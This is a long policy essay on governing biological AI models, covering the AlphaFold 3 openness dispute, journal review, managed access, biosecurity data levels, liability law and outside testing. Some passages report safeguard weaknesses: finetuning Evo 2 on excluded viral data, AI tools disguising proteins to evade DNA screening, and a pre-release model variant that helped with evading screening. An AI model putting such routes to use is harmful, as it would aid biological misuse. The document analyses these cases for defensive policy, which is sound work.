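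Within days of *Nature* publishing the AlphaFold 3 paper without its code, structural biologists objected in an open letter. *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, by Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues, argued that the disclosure would suit an announcement on a company website, but that a scientific paper has to let others test and build on the work. One of the letter's writers, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and had repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. According to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst*, he told the editors that publishing without code would be a mistake, and he never saw the revised version. More than 1,000 scientists had signed the letter by the end of the month. Several accused *Nature* of applying different rules to academics and companies. The journal replied in an editorial that most of the world's research is privately funded and never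 reaches peer review, and that it wanted companies to submit their work.

The protest seems to have had some effect. The companies raised the daily limit to 20 and said they were working on releasing the model for academic use within six months. They published the code on 11 November 2024. Applicants for the weights had to fill in a form and wait two or three days for approval, according to Goddard (2024) in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*. *Nature* reported the release under the headline *AI protein-prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open* (Callaway, 2024).

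Skipper listed biosecurity among the factors that *Nature* considers when authors withhold code. But John Jumper, one of the paper's senior authors, reportedly told the press that the companies had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits far outweighed the added biosecurity risk. ASBMB's opinion article *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* said that DeepMind had never explicitly given biosecurity as its reason. The company had clear commercial reasons to keep the model closed.

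If scientists come to see biosecurity claims as a cover for trade secrecy, they will also protest when a developer withholds a dangerous model in good faith. An editor could guard against this by asking any author who cites biosecurity for the assessment behind the claim, and by letting at least one referee run the code in confidence. The risk of pandemics did not require *Nature* to refuse Dunbrack this access.

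### The case for openness

The scientists who signed the letter had good reasons, which a policy on biological AI has to address. One is replication. Readers of a paper cannot tell whether its model works as claimed unless someone outside the company can run it on new cases. GEN also reports that researchers learned a lot from studying how AlphaFold 2 works. Mohammed AlQuraishi's group at Columbia University rebuilt it as OpenFold and found that it could predict the rough shape of one common protein structure after training only on another. Such work requires control over training, which a web server does not give.

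Outside testing matters for safety as well. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes how some of the researchers who now want to restrict pathogen data took Evo 2, an open-weight model, and trained it further on the human-infecting viruses that the Arc Institute had left out. The altered model became better at predicting the sequences of such viruses and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. The researchers needed the weights to show that this safeguard was partly reversible. When a developer keeps its model closed, the public has to trust the developer's own tests.

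Openness also helps people defend against disease. Turner gives the example of COVID-19 in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026). Scientists openly shared the first genome of the virus on 10 January 2020, before most governments had begun to respond. Moderna and BioNTech were using such data to choose their vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. In December 2019, nobody could have listed everyone who would need the data.

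The last argument concerns fairness. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that tests of legitimacy tend to favour established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. A scientist at a small university in a poor country may not have an institutional email address that a vetting officer recognises. Wankowicz and colleagues point out that the largest models are already becoming too expensive for universities to train. If companies also keep the results to themselves, academic biologists will depend on those companies for basic tools.

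Fairness is also partly an argument for hosted services over free weights. Running downloaded weights takes computers and skill, so free weights can be useless to the poorest groups. A hosted service supplies the computing and a simple interface, and a funder could make it free. This helps biologists who want predictions but does much less for those who want to study or adapt the model, unless the host lets users train it further on their own data, as some services do.

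For most models, which pose little risk, the arguments for openness are clearly stronger. For the few dangerous ones, vetted referees and testers could provide most of the replication and outside scrutiny. The hardest benefit to preserve is the unexpected discovery of a use or flaw by someone no vetting officer would have thought to admit.

### Journals as gatekeepers

Journals have tried to control dangerous knowledge before, most famously with the H5N1 ferret experiments. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted one to *Nature*. That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals omit the details that would let others repeat the work.

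The editors held the papers back while officials looked for a way to give the missing details to scientists and health agencies that needed them, but no working system for this existed. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication. In March the advisory board considered revised versions and changed its mind, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

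The review started after the experiments were over and the manuscripts had reached other scientists. It also offered a poor choice between publishing everything and withholding the essential part from almost everyone, including people tracking bird flu in the wild.

In 2025 *Science* published a study in which Microsoft researchers tested whether AI tools could disguise dangerous proteins well enough to evade DNA suppliers' screening. The researchers judged that some of their data and software could help someone do this. According to Carter and Butchello, Microsoft worked with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation, to set up tiered access to these materials. This let readers learn of the weakness and suppliers fix it without giving everyone the means to exploit it.

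Unlike in 2012, someone was ready to vet applicants and hold the sensitive files. The case was also easier than most because the study was about evading a safeguard, which made the danger obvious to the researchers, and because Microsoft, one of the world's richest companies, could afford the arrangement. A university group whose model unintentionally predicts viral transmissibility may not notice the danger, and would struggle to pay for such an arrangement if it did. One participant in Carter and Butchello's project suggested that journals create or support platforms for the tools and data they publish.

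Timing also limits what journals can do, because many developers post a preprint (a paper that has not yet been peer reviewed) and the model's weights online months before an editor sees the work. But if leading journals refused papers on high-risk models unless a biosecurity review had taken place before release, scientists who hoped to publish there would have to arrange the review before posting the weights. Journals could therefore penalize skipping review without having to block any uploads. The policy would not affect developers who don't care about publishing in journals.

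NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, already requires authors to attach a checklist to every paper. One question is whether the paper describes safeguards for the responsible release of models or data with a high risk of misuse. Authors can answer yes, no or not applicable, where "not applicable" means that the paper poses no such risk.

"Not applicable" is often the correct answer to the question about safeguards. A group whose model predicts how well an industrial enzyme survives heat has no safeguards to describe. But a group that trained a model on viral genomes and never tested it for dangerous capabilities can give the same answer, perhaps sincerely. The referees are mostly experts in machine learning and have no particular reason to doubt it. The question is nearly worthless as a biosecurity review because only the author assesses the risk. It may still have some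 value as a prompt, because it makes people who have never thought about misuse consider it briefly.

A factual question would be harder to dodge. Conferences could ask whether the training data included viruses that infect humans or livestock, or measurements of how mutations change a virus's behaviour. Referees could compare the answer with the paper's description of its data, and if the answer is yes, the conference could send the paper to someone with the right expertise.

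### Paying for managed access and giving credit for it

Carter and Butchello recommend that funders offer free or cheap computing to developers who follow proper managed-access procedures, and pay for new platforms where none exist. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, has already committed to such a platform for its biological AI tools. A shared platform would handle most of the tasks academic groups find hard, including licences, vetting and maintenance. It would need secure long-term funding, because if it closed after one grant, developers would have to either take their models offline or publish the weights.

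Free hosting would make it cheaper for academic groups to act on a bad result, as ample computing does for national laboratories. Suppose $120,000 of the $200,000 review cost in the invented example were for hosting. If a funder paid that part, the weight a developer must give to harm to strangers for review to be worthwhile would fall from 4% to 1.6%. Developers who gave such harm no weight would still have no reason to look for danger.

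Vetting could also be less work for each developer if universities did it. *Know your scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes a system modelled on the checks that banks make on their customers. Research institutions would vouch for their own staff and take responsibility for vetting them, and the hosts of models would screen outputs and monitor use. A professor with a risky model would then not have to investigate strangers. The drawback, which worries advocates of fairness, is that people without a recognised institution would have nobody to vouch for them.

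None of this addresses Turner's point about promotion. Universities could tell promotion committees to count a managed-access release as they count open software. A platform that logs use would help, because a candidate could show how many laboratories relied on her model, which is better evidence of its value than a download count. But each university sets its own criteria, and if open software took years to gain recognition, managed access probably will too. Journals and funders can act sooner. Committees already count journal articles about restricted models, so editors help researchers earn credit by accepting them.

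If committees rewarded academics simply for restricting their models, academics would have a new reason to close harmless ones, and some would do so to protect a start-up. It would be better to reward a documented review, whatever its conclusion, so that a scientist who tests a model carefully and then releases everything gets as much credit as one who finds a danger.

Careful teams could also be put at less of a disadvantage in the race to publish. *The time window before biological AI spreads* (2026) proposes governing the embargo window, the period before a biological model becomes widely available, and using it for evaluation. It adds that testers should allow for what a model might do after someone trains it on more data, which the Evo 2 experiment shows is realistic. Testing done while a paper awaits publication delays nobody. Journals could also agree to consider a paper on its merits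 even if a rival published during its biosecurity review. This would require very little of them and would remove the main reason careful teams fear coming second.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

The proposal to restrict a narrow band of biological data, which Pannu and others published in *Science* in February 2026, would largely leave academic rewards alone. Its five Biosecurity Data Levels borrow their name from the safety levels of biological laboratories, but a given data level does not correspond to the laboratory level with the same number. Bloomfield and colleagues set out the levels in a companion paper:

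| Level | Data that could teach a model |
|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells |
| 2 | Traits such as host range or evasion of diagnostic tests, in virus families that could cause pandemics in animals |
| 3 | Transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion or resistance to treatment, in virus families likely to infect humans |
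| 4 | How to enhance transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion beyond known natural strains, in families likely to cause human pandemics |

Level 0 data would carry no restrictions. Controls on the other levels would tighten as risk rose, with measures such as access logs and limits on bulk downloads. The most sensitive data would stay in secure research environments, where approved scientists would run their code and take away only checked results. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way. The rules would apply only to newly created data.

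Restricting access to dangerous data would improve the incentives of most academic developers. A group that never touched restricted data could publish its code and weights as usual, and its members could earn promotion while posing little danger. Bloomfield and colleagues also argue that releasing an open model is less worrying if misusers cannot get the data needed to retrain it. Controls would apply to the few laboratories that produce dangerous data rather than the thousand or more groups that produce models.

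Some of the burden would fall on virologists, who also earn credit for sharing data and whose journals require it. The promotion problem would return at the top levels, because scientists could not take the weights of models trained on the most hazardous material out of the secure environments. But far fewer people would face it, and scientists might still apply to enter a secure environment if it held the best available data. *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* (2026) discusses secure, tiered data-sharing partly as a way to address the shortage of accurate, well-curated biological data.

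The levels treat measurements of how viruses behave as the most dangerous data, on the assumption, which may be wrong, that little can be learned from a genome alone about how a virus spreads. Bloomfield and colleagues note that several models predict viral fitness (how well a virus thrives and reproduces) from sequences only, and that their framework would need revision if models can generalise that far. A great many viral sequences are already public, and rules for new data cannot withdraw them. Jaime Yassif, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, considers it an open question whether controls on human pathogen data would be enough or would have to cover much more of biology.

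Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a serious outbreak. Turner, who admires the proposal, asks how that would have worked in January 2020. Early studies of how mutations in the COVID-19 virus affected its binding to human cells might well have fallen into level 3 or 4. An expert panel would have had to decide whether to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how far the virus would spread, and possibly before the panel had ever met. Regulators could instead make data on any newly reported human virus open immediately unless the panel voted to restrict them. That would have helped vaccine makers in 2020, but it would also open the data on a new virus when hardly anyone was immune to it.

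## Legal liability and statutory duties

People often expect companies to be careful because victims can sue them. In the formula for whether review is worthwhile, a lawsuit is a penalty tied to harm. The developer loses at most its whole wealth, W, and only with probability a. The invented example set a at one in ten without explaining why. The course of a single lawsuit shows what a depends on.

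Suppose a start-up trains a model to predict which mutations help a virus spread, and posts the weights online without a biosecurity review. Two years later a man trains the model further on his own computer, uses it to alter a virus and starts an outbreak. Police find the files on his laptop. A woman whose husband died in the outbreak sues the start-up.

Her most likely claim is negligence, that the start-up caused the death by failing to take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls negligence the only kind of tort liability (civil liability for harming others) that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. Plaintiffs must prove a duty, a breach, causation and an injury, each to the standard of more likely than not, according to Lawfare, a legal policy site. No court is known to have decided a negligence claim about a biological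 AI model, so the best guides are legal scholars and older cases about anthrax, fertiliser and guns.

### The plaintiff and the court

The widow can sue in the start-up's home state. Courts in other states may decide that posting a file on a public website is too slight a connection with their state for them to hear the case.

Many other victims would get nothing. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court refused to compensate businesses that lost income when a gas leak emptied a neighbourhood, because the leak had not injured the owners or damaged their property. Most American courts follow a similar rule. Much of the cost of a pandemic is lost income of this kind, so a developer's potential liability is well below the harm to society, even if the developer could pay every successful claim.

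### Duty of care

The widow would start from the general rule that people must take reasonable care not to physically injure others. According to a summary on the legal blog Barnold Law (2024), most American courts hold a defendant liable for negligently enabling someone else to cause harm if the harm was reasonably foreseeable, though states may differ a good deal over AI.

A plaintiff's best precedent is the Florida Supreme Court's *United States of America v. Maureen Stevens* (2008). Robert Stevens, who worked for a publisher in Boca Raton, died in 2001 after inhaling anthrax sent through the post. His widow sued the federal government and Battelle, a private research organisation, for failing to keep their anthrax secure. The defendants replied that they had no special relationship with Stevens and were not responsible for a stranger's crime. The Florida court held that a laboratory handling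 such material owes the public a duty of reasonable care. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that had asked for the ruling, later quoted its statement that the defendants had "affirmatively chosen to work with an ultrahazardous substance".

The start-up would reply that it published a useful scientific tool, whereas the laboratories let someone steal a poison. Courts limit the duty of people who distribute useful things. Car dealers need not check that their customers have driving licences. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun makers owed no duty of careful marketing to people shot with illegally obtained handguns. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), a woman fell seriously ill with COVID-19 after her husband allegedly caught it at work. The California Supreme Court accepted that such infections were foreseeable but refused to impose a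 duty on employers because the consequences for businesses and the courts would be too great. A judge facing thousands of claims over an engineered virus could reason the same way.

Ramakrishnan rejects as indefensible the view of some in the AI industry that developers of underlying models should not be liable for misuse, though he accepts that courts may need to tailor the duty so that developers don't withhold useful abilities. One of his reasons for leniency is that nobody can foresee every misuse of a general-purpose model, but he notes that foresight is easier with a narrow one. This reason is therefore less helpful to the start-up, because a model that predicts viral transmissibility has one obvious dangerous use.

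The outcome would depend on the state. A Florida court could fairly easily extend *Stevens* from stolen anthrax to published model weights, while a New York court that followed *Hamilton* might dismiss the case before trial.

### Breach

American judges often weigh the cost of a precaution against the probability and size of the loss it would prevent, a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). If a review costs $200,000 and prevents an expected loss of $5 million, skipping it is clearly negligent under this test.

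But the jury would not have those numbers. The start-up would say that nobody could have estimated the risk, that vaccine designers had benefited from the model, and that hardly anyone else in the field did reviews. The last point is true. Epoch AI found that only 3% of the models in its database reported a risk assessment or a risk-related evaluation, and most of those were frontier language models. Common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but it doesn't settle the question. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugs without working radios missed a storm forecast and lost their barges. Few owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the tugs' owners liable because a whole trade may lag behind what is reasonable.

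A breach of duty is also hard to see from outside. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes frontier developers' safety practices, testing procedures and governance as highly opaque. A lawsuit partly solves this, because the plaintiff can demand internal emails and question staff under oath. The plaintiff should easily discover that the start-up did no review at all.

If a start-up tested its model, found that it could help someone enhance a virus and released it anyway, the test report would prove that the company knew. A jury could then add punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim. Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits therefore discourages AI developers from investigating their own products, as it has discouraged makers of toxic substances. Regulators in other industries require tests, but AI developers mostly face no such requirement. Developers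 do have some legal reason to test, because they can use careful testing as evidence in their defence. But if a small company expects to be sued only if its own records contain something damaging, its lawyer may advise that not testing is the cheapest option.

### Causation through a criminal

The widow must also show that the breach led to the death, not only that the attacker used the model. If the start-up's fault was skipping a review, she has to show that a review would have made a difference, for example by leading the company to withhold the weights. The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks plaintiffs will often fail to prove this, because it is hard to say what extra testing of an opaque model would have found. He would make developers of dangerous models liable without proof of carelessness.

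Ramakrishnan replies that courts already accept weaker proof of causation when plaintiffs would otherwise have no hope of proving it. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman died of a rare lung disease after a pharmacy gave her twice the maximum dose of a drug. The appeals court let the trial judge infer that the overdose caused the disease, since giving an excessive dose is careless precisely because it raises the risk of side effects. The widow could likewise argue that skipping a biosecurity review is careless because of the risk of biological attack, and that such an attack followed.

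The attacker's crime is a separate obstacle to liability, because a defendant is responsible only for consequences close enough to its conduct, a limit called proximate cause. Battelle raised this point in *Stevens*, but the trial court refused to dismiss the case, according to the Eleventh Circuit. Under an influential restatement of American law, a crime does not excuse a defendant if the risk of that crime is what made its conduct negligent. Lior (2024) observes in *Holding AI Accountable* that most scholars writing about AI liability have sidestepped causation.

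By contrast, two federal appeals courts rejected claims against manufacturers of common fertiliser chemicals that terrorists had used to make bombs. Victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing sued in *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), and the owner of the World Trade Center sued over the 1993 bombing there in *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999). Both argued that the manufacturers could have made the chemicals harder to detonate. The judges thought the attacks too remote from the sale of fertiliser, and in the second case they stressed that the bombers had altered the product.

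An attacker who retrains a model resembles a bomber who mixes fertiliser with fuel, but the cases differ in how much warning the product's maker had. Scientists have publicly warned about models that predict viral transmissibility, so a company that trained a model to do this would struggle to argue that misuse was unforeseeable. A plaintiff seems to have about an even chance of proving foreseeability against that company, and almost no chance in a suit over a general protein model.

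### Tracing the harm to one model

In the hypothetical case, the police were lucky to find the laptop, because a virus has no label identifying the model used to design it. The attacker might also have used several models, or a version of the start-up's model that a stranger had finetuned. Even with physical spores to compare with laboratory stocks, the FBI took more than eight years to close the case of the 2001 anthrax letters. A panel of the US National Research Council concluded in 2011 that the science alone could not prove where the spores came from.

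Courts have sometimes helped plaintiffs who cannot prove which defendant harmed them. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, and the court made each of them prove that his shot had not caused the injury. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women whose mothers had taken a harmful drug could not tell which company had made the pills. The California Supreme Court let them recover from each manufacturer according to its share of the market. That approach would be harder to apply to biological AI models, because they differ greatly from one another, whereas the pills were interchangeable, and because a free model has no sales from which to calculate a market share.

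A hosted service, by contrast, keeps logs that could show exactly what the attacker asked for. Ramakrishnan points out that releasing open weights, the riskier option, therefore makes a developer harder to sue. Suppose that the probability of catastrophe is 10 in a million, and that victims can trace the harm to the model and win in half of cases if it is hosted but only a tenth if its weights are open. For a company worth $300 million, the expected damages are $1,500 with hosting and $300 with open weights. The $1,200 difference is trivial next to the cost of running the service, but it adds slightly to the incentive to release the weights. Negligence law offsets this a little, because a jury may regard the open release itself as careless.

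### Product liability and licence waivers

The widow might do better to claim that the model is a defective product, since manufacturers can be liable for some defects without proof of carelessness. American courts haven't settled whether software is a product or a service. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida treated an AI chatbot as a product, and some appeals courts have said the same of other apps.

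Product liability covers only things that a business sells or distributes commercially, so it excludes many open releases and all thefts, as Ramakrishnan notes. A chatbot that encourages a user's suicide has malfunctioned, and Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from that alone. But the start-up's model did what its makers intended when it predicted which mutations help a virus spread, so it is less clear what was defective.

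A third route is strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. Ramakrishnan accepts that designing new pathogens could plausibly qualify. But courts have generally applied this rule to users of dangerous things rather than their suppliers, and an activity that becomes common no longer counts as abnormal.

Open licences usually provide software "as is" and disclaim liability. That can protect a developer from a drug company that accepted the licence and downloaded a faulty model, but the licence does not bind people who never accepted it, such as a patient's widow. Lawfare explains that contracts can limit the duty of care in some cases, but that the duty doesn't come from contract and is owed to everyone a company foreseeably endangers. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, favours a narrow role for tort, but finds no American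 law that shields software from liability and concedes that contracts cannot deal with catastrophic harm to outsiders.

A licence that forbids weapons work might even hurt the developer, because it shows that someone there had foreseen the danger.

### Assets and insurance

Finally, the start-up has to be able to pay, and as a judgment-proof party it would not pay in full for an outbreak. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence still gives such a company better incentives than strict liability does, because it can escape ruin by being careful. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets that could cause $200 billion in damage. With no precautions the chance of catastrophe is 2%. It can choose among three safety regimes:

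| Regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected loss of assets | Total if always liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million |

The last two columns follow from his figures. The comprehensive regime is best for society, because it prevents $800 million more in expected damage than the advanced one for an extra $150 million. Under strict liability, the developer picks the basic regime because it has the lowest total cost. If courts instead excuse any developer that adopts at least the advanced regime, adopting it costs $50 million, less than the $60 million for the basic regime, so negligence leads to more caution than strict liability. But if courts demand the comprehensive regime, the developer will stay with the basic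 one and risk liability, because its assets limit how much it can lose.

The table also assumes that victims always trace the harm and win. If they do so one time in ten, a developer under strict liability does best with no precautions, because its expected loss is $10 million, compared with $15 million for the basic regime.

If the widow suing the start-up has an even chance at each of the four disputed steps (duty, breach, causation and tracing), and the steps are independent, her chance of winning is one in 16, compared with one in ten in the invented example. The steps are not really independent, since judges tend to be lenient about causation when the carelessness is glaring. At one in 16, with $300 million to lose, a $200,000 review would save the start-up about $94 in expected damages, or about $190 if completing the review freed it from liability altogether.

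Insurance is unlikely to make much difference to this. Many business policies exclude communicable disease, and since January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, has offered them optional exclusions for generative AI. An insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to ask about it. Even an insurer that covered the risk in a $10 million policy would expect to pay out about $6 on this release, which is less than an hour of an expert's time costs.

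### The same lawsuit against other developers

If a federal agency's own scientists released a biological AI model and someone died as a result, the victim's widow would sue under the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence. She would first have to file a claim with the agency. She could not get a jury trial or punitive damages, and victims injured abroad could not sue under the Act.

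The biggest obstacle to suing under the Federal Tort Claims Act is the discretionary-function exception, which protects officials' policy judgements even when they are bad ones. Deciding whether the scientific benefits of publishing a model outweigh the security risk seems to be such a judgement. But the exception doesn't apply when a rule leaves the official no choice. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed a claim by the family of an infant who caught polio from an oral vaccine, because they alleged that an agency had licensed it without obtaining safety data that its regulations required. A mandatory biosecurity review would therefore expose an agency to lawsuits as well as discipline, which gives the agency a reason to prefer non-binding guidance to binding rules.

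Even a successful claim would have little effect on the people who made the decision. Federal employees are personally immune from most negligence claims over their work, and damages normally come from a central Treasury fund rather than the agency's budget. The *Stevens* case ended in 2011, ten years after the death, when the government agreed to pay the family $2.5 million.

The Act does not cover the contractors that run most national laboratories, but the widow could sue one of them under state law. The contractor might argue that it was only following the government's instructions, which can be a defence. If it lost, the Department of Energy's standard laboratory contract would generally require the department to reimburse what the contractor's insurance didn't cover, unless the contractor's managers had acted in bad faith, committed wilful misconduct or failed to use prudent business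 judgement. The government's separate indemnity for nuclear accidents would not apply to a virus.

A state university's liability depends on its state. States are generally immune from private lawsuits in federal court, and since 2019 in one another's courts too, unless they consent. Washington has agreed to be liable in its own courts as if it were a private person, so a victim's widow could sue the University of Washington there without any special cap on damages. Texas has consented to far fewer suits, covering injuries from things such as vehicles and the use of tangible property, with a limit of $250,000 per person. Its courts have held that information is not tangible property, so a model's weights probably aren't either.

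In *Regents of the University of California v. Doe* (1997), a man sued the university in federal court over a job at Lawrence Livermore, which the university then ran. The Supreme Court held that the university kept its immunity as a state institution even though the federal government had promised to cover any loss.

A private university such as Stanford lacks this immunity, and its endowment of tens of billions of dollars makes it a more attractive defendant than most start-ups. But Massachusetts caps a charity's liability at $20,000 for torts committed while directly pursuing its charitable purposes. Harvard, MIT and the Broad Institute could argue that the cap covers publishing a research model. The individual scientists could still face claims, and a court in another state might refuse to apply the cap.

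| Developer | Main obstacle for the widow | Who pays if she wins |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | Little money | The company, up to its assets |
| Large company | Duty, causation and tracing | The company |
| Federal agency | Discretionary-function exception | The Treasury |
| Laboratory contractor | Defence of following government instructions | Mostly the government |
| University of Washington | Must sue in Washington's courts | The state |
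| Texas public university | Immunity for most claims | The state, up to $250,000 per person |
| Stanford | Duty, causation and tracing | The university |
| Private university in Massachusetts | $20,000 cap | The university, up to the cap |

For the same model and the same death, the most a developer could have to pay from its own funds ranges from little or nothing for a federal agency, or $20,000 for a private university in Massachusetts, to tens of billions of dollars for Stanford or a large company. This gives some support to the claim about companies, since a large company could have to pay more than a public developer. But Stanford could have to pay more than almost any start-up, and even the richest defendants would have only a small chance of losing in court.

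### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will make it easier to sue over software. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court may presume the defect or the link if the claimant shows it is likely. A licence cannot waive this liability, and the manufacturer remains fully liable even if a third party's act contributed to the damage alongside the defect.

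Those rules would remove several of the widow's problems, but would leave open whether a model that works as intended is defective. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, given its reasonably foreseeable use. A court would have to stretch "reasonably foreseeable use" to include use by a terrorist.

The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A professor who posts a model under a truly open licence is therefore exempt, whatever the model can do. If a company then builds the model into a product, the company, not the professor, is liable for the model's defects. The directive covers companies that charge for access, and probably also those that give weights away to attract customers. The European Commission had proposed a second directive to make negligence claims over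 AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

This liability still arises only after someone is hurt, so the review formula applies to it with a somewhat larger a.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes duties before release, but it exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Many university models fit that description.

Companies' biological models mostly fall outside the Act's rules for a different reason. The rules for general-purpose models cover those that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission's guidelines presume that a model can do this if it was trained with more than 10^23 computing operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. The largest biological models have used about 10^24 operations, according to Epoch AI, but they generate sequences and structures, so they don't meet the second condition.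 The guidelines similarly exclude a chess-playing model despite its large training run.

The EU AI Act's stricter duties, which include testing for serious risks and reducing them, apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission can designate smaller models, but only if they are general-purpose.

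### State laws on frontier models

The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal regime requiring review before release, outside audits or incident reports. According to the Congressional Research Service, no overarching federal biosecurity law has enforceable penalties beyond the programme that controls listed pathogens and toxins. That programme does not cover model weights.

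Some states have passed their own laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained on broad data using more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and must tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with biological weapons. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

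New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in March 2026 aligned it closely with California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the two laws have the same computing and revenue thresholds. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours. Fines for repeat violations can reach $3 million, according to Mondaq. Lawmakers dropped an earlier draft's requirement for outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, so a company can satisfy the law with a review by its own staff.

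Like the other laws, Illinois's SB 315 covers developers based on the scale of their computing or revenue. Some of these laws may not remain in force, because President Trump signed an order in December 2025 directing federal agencies to look for ways to challenge state AI laws.

New York's law exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, but California's does not. The difference hardly matters at present because the largest biological training runs use a hundredth of the computation needed to reach either law's threshold. Epoch AI estimates that a run of 10^24 operations costs in the high millions of dollars. At the same price per operation, a university would have to spend hundreds of millions to reach the threshold.

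| Rule | Operations needed | Compared with the largest biological models |
|---|---|---|
| EU general-purpose rules | 10^23, plus generating language, images or video | Ten times lower, but wrong kind of output |
| EU systemic-risk rules | 10^25 | Ten times higher |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | A hundred times higher |

Lowering the state thresholds would not be enough to cover specialized biological models, because the laws also require a model to be general in its output. Google DeepMind's owner is large enough that California requires it to publish a framework for its frontier language models, but it need not include AlphaFold 3, which is not a frontier model. Computing power is also a poor guide to danger in biology. Epoch AI thinks that the availability and quality of data limit biological models more than computing power does, perhaps especially for abilities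 that someone could misuse. A small model trained on measurements of viral transmissibility could be more worrying than a huge one trained on plant proteins.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report safety tests and security measures for models trained mainly on biological sequences using more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the threshold for other models. The largest biological models would have exceeded the lower threshold. The order did not require companies to run any tests, and it did not apply to universities training their own models. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

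## Reputation, customers and trade secrecy at companies

Few laws require companies to review biological AI models, and lawsuits come late, if at all. Much of the case for trusting companies therefore rests on their reputations. In the formula, a company's reputation can suffer after a disaster (R) or because it skipped review (S).

Reputation can make a company careful only if outsiders can see whether it reviewed its model, or can at least trace harm back to the company. Someone whose opinion matters to the company, such as a customer, employee, investor or regulator, must then react. The few makers of frontier language models meet these conditions much better than the many small biotechnology firms.

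An example with invented numbers illustrates how much the difference matters. Suppose a large company sells $10 billion of services a year. If it skips a review, there is a 50% chance that outsiders notice, and the scandal would cost it 0.1% of a year's sales. Its expected loss is $5 million, or 25 times the $200,000 that review costs in the earlier example. A biotechnology firm with sales of $5 million might lose 10% of them in a scandal, but if the chance of anyone noticing is 2%, its expected loss is only $10,000.

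### What outsiders can see

Anyone with an account can question a chatbot, so a company cannot hide a change in which questions its chatbot answers, whatever the cause. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risks, runs a test called BioTIER, whose 542 prompts range from harmless biology to topics that it thinks companies should restrict. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes regular runs on models from ten developers. Most scores barely changed in the month to 5 November, but the share of harmless questions that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%.

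Some companies also let outsiders test a model before release. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, about three weeks before the public got it. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant without its separate filtering software rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every one. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the early variant lacked only a second layer of protection. OpenAI fixed this weakness before release, and the public could read about it two weeks afterwards.

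Outside testing depends on the company's goodwill. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* points out that companies often define the scope of the tests themselves, and that nothing requires them to act on the findings.

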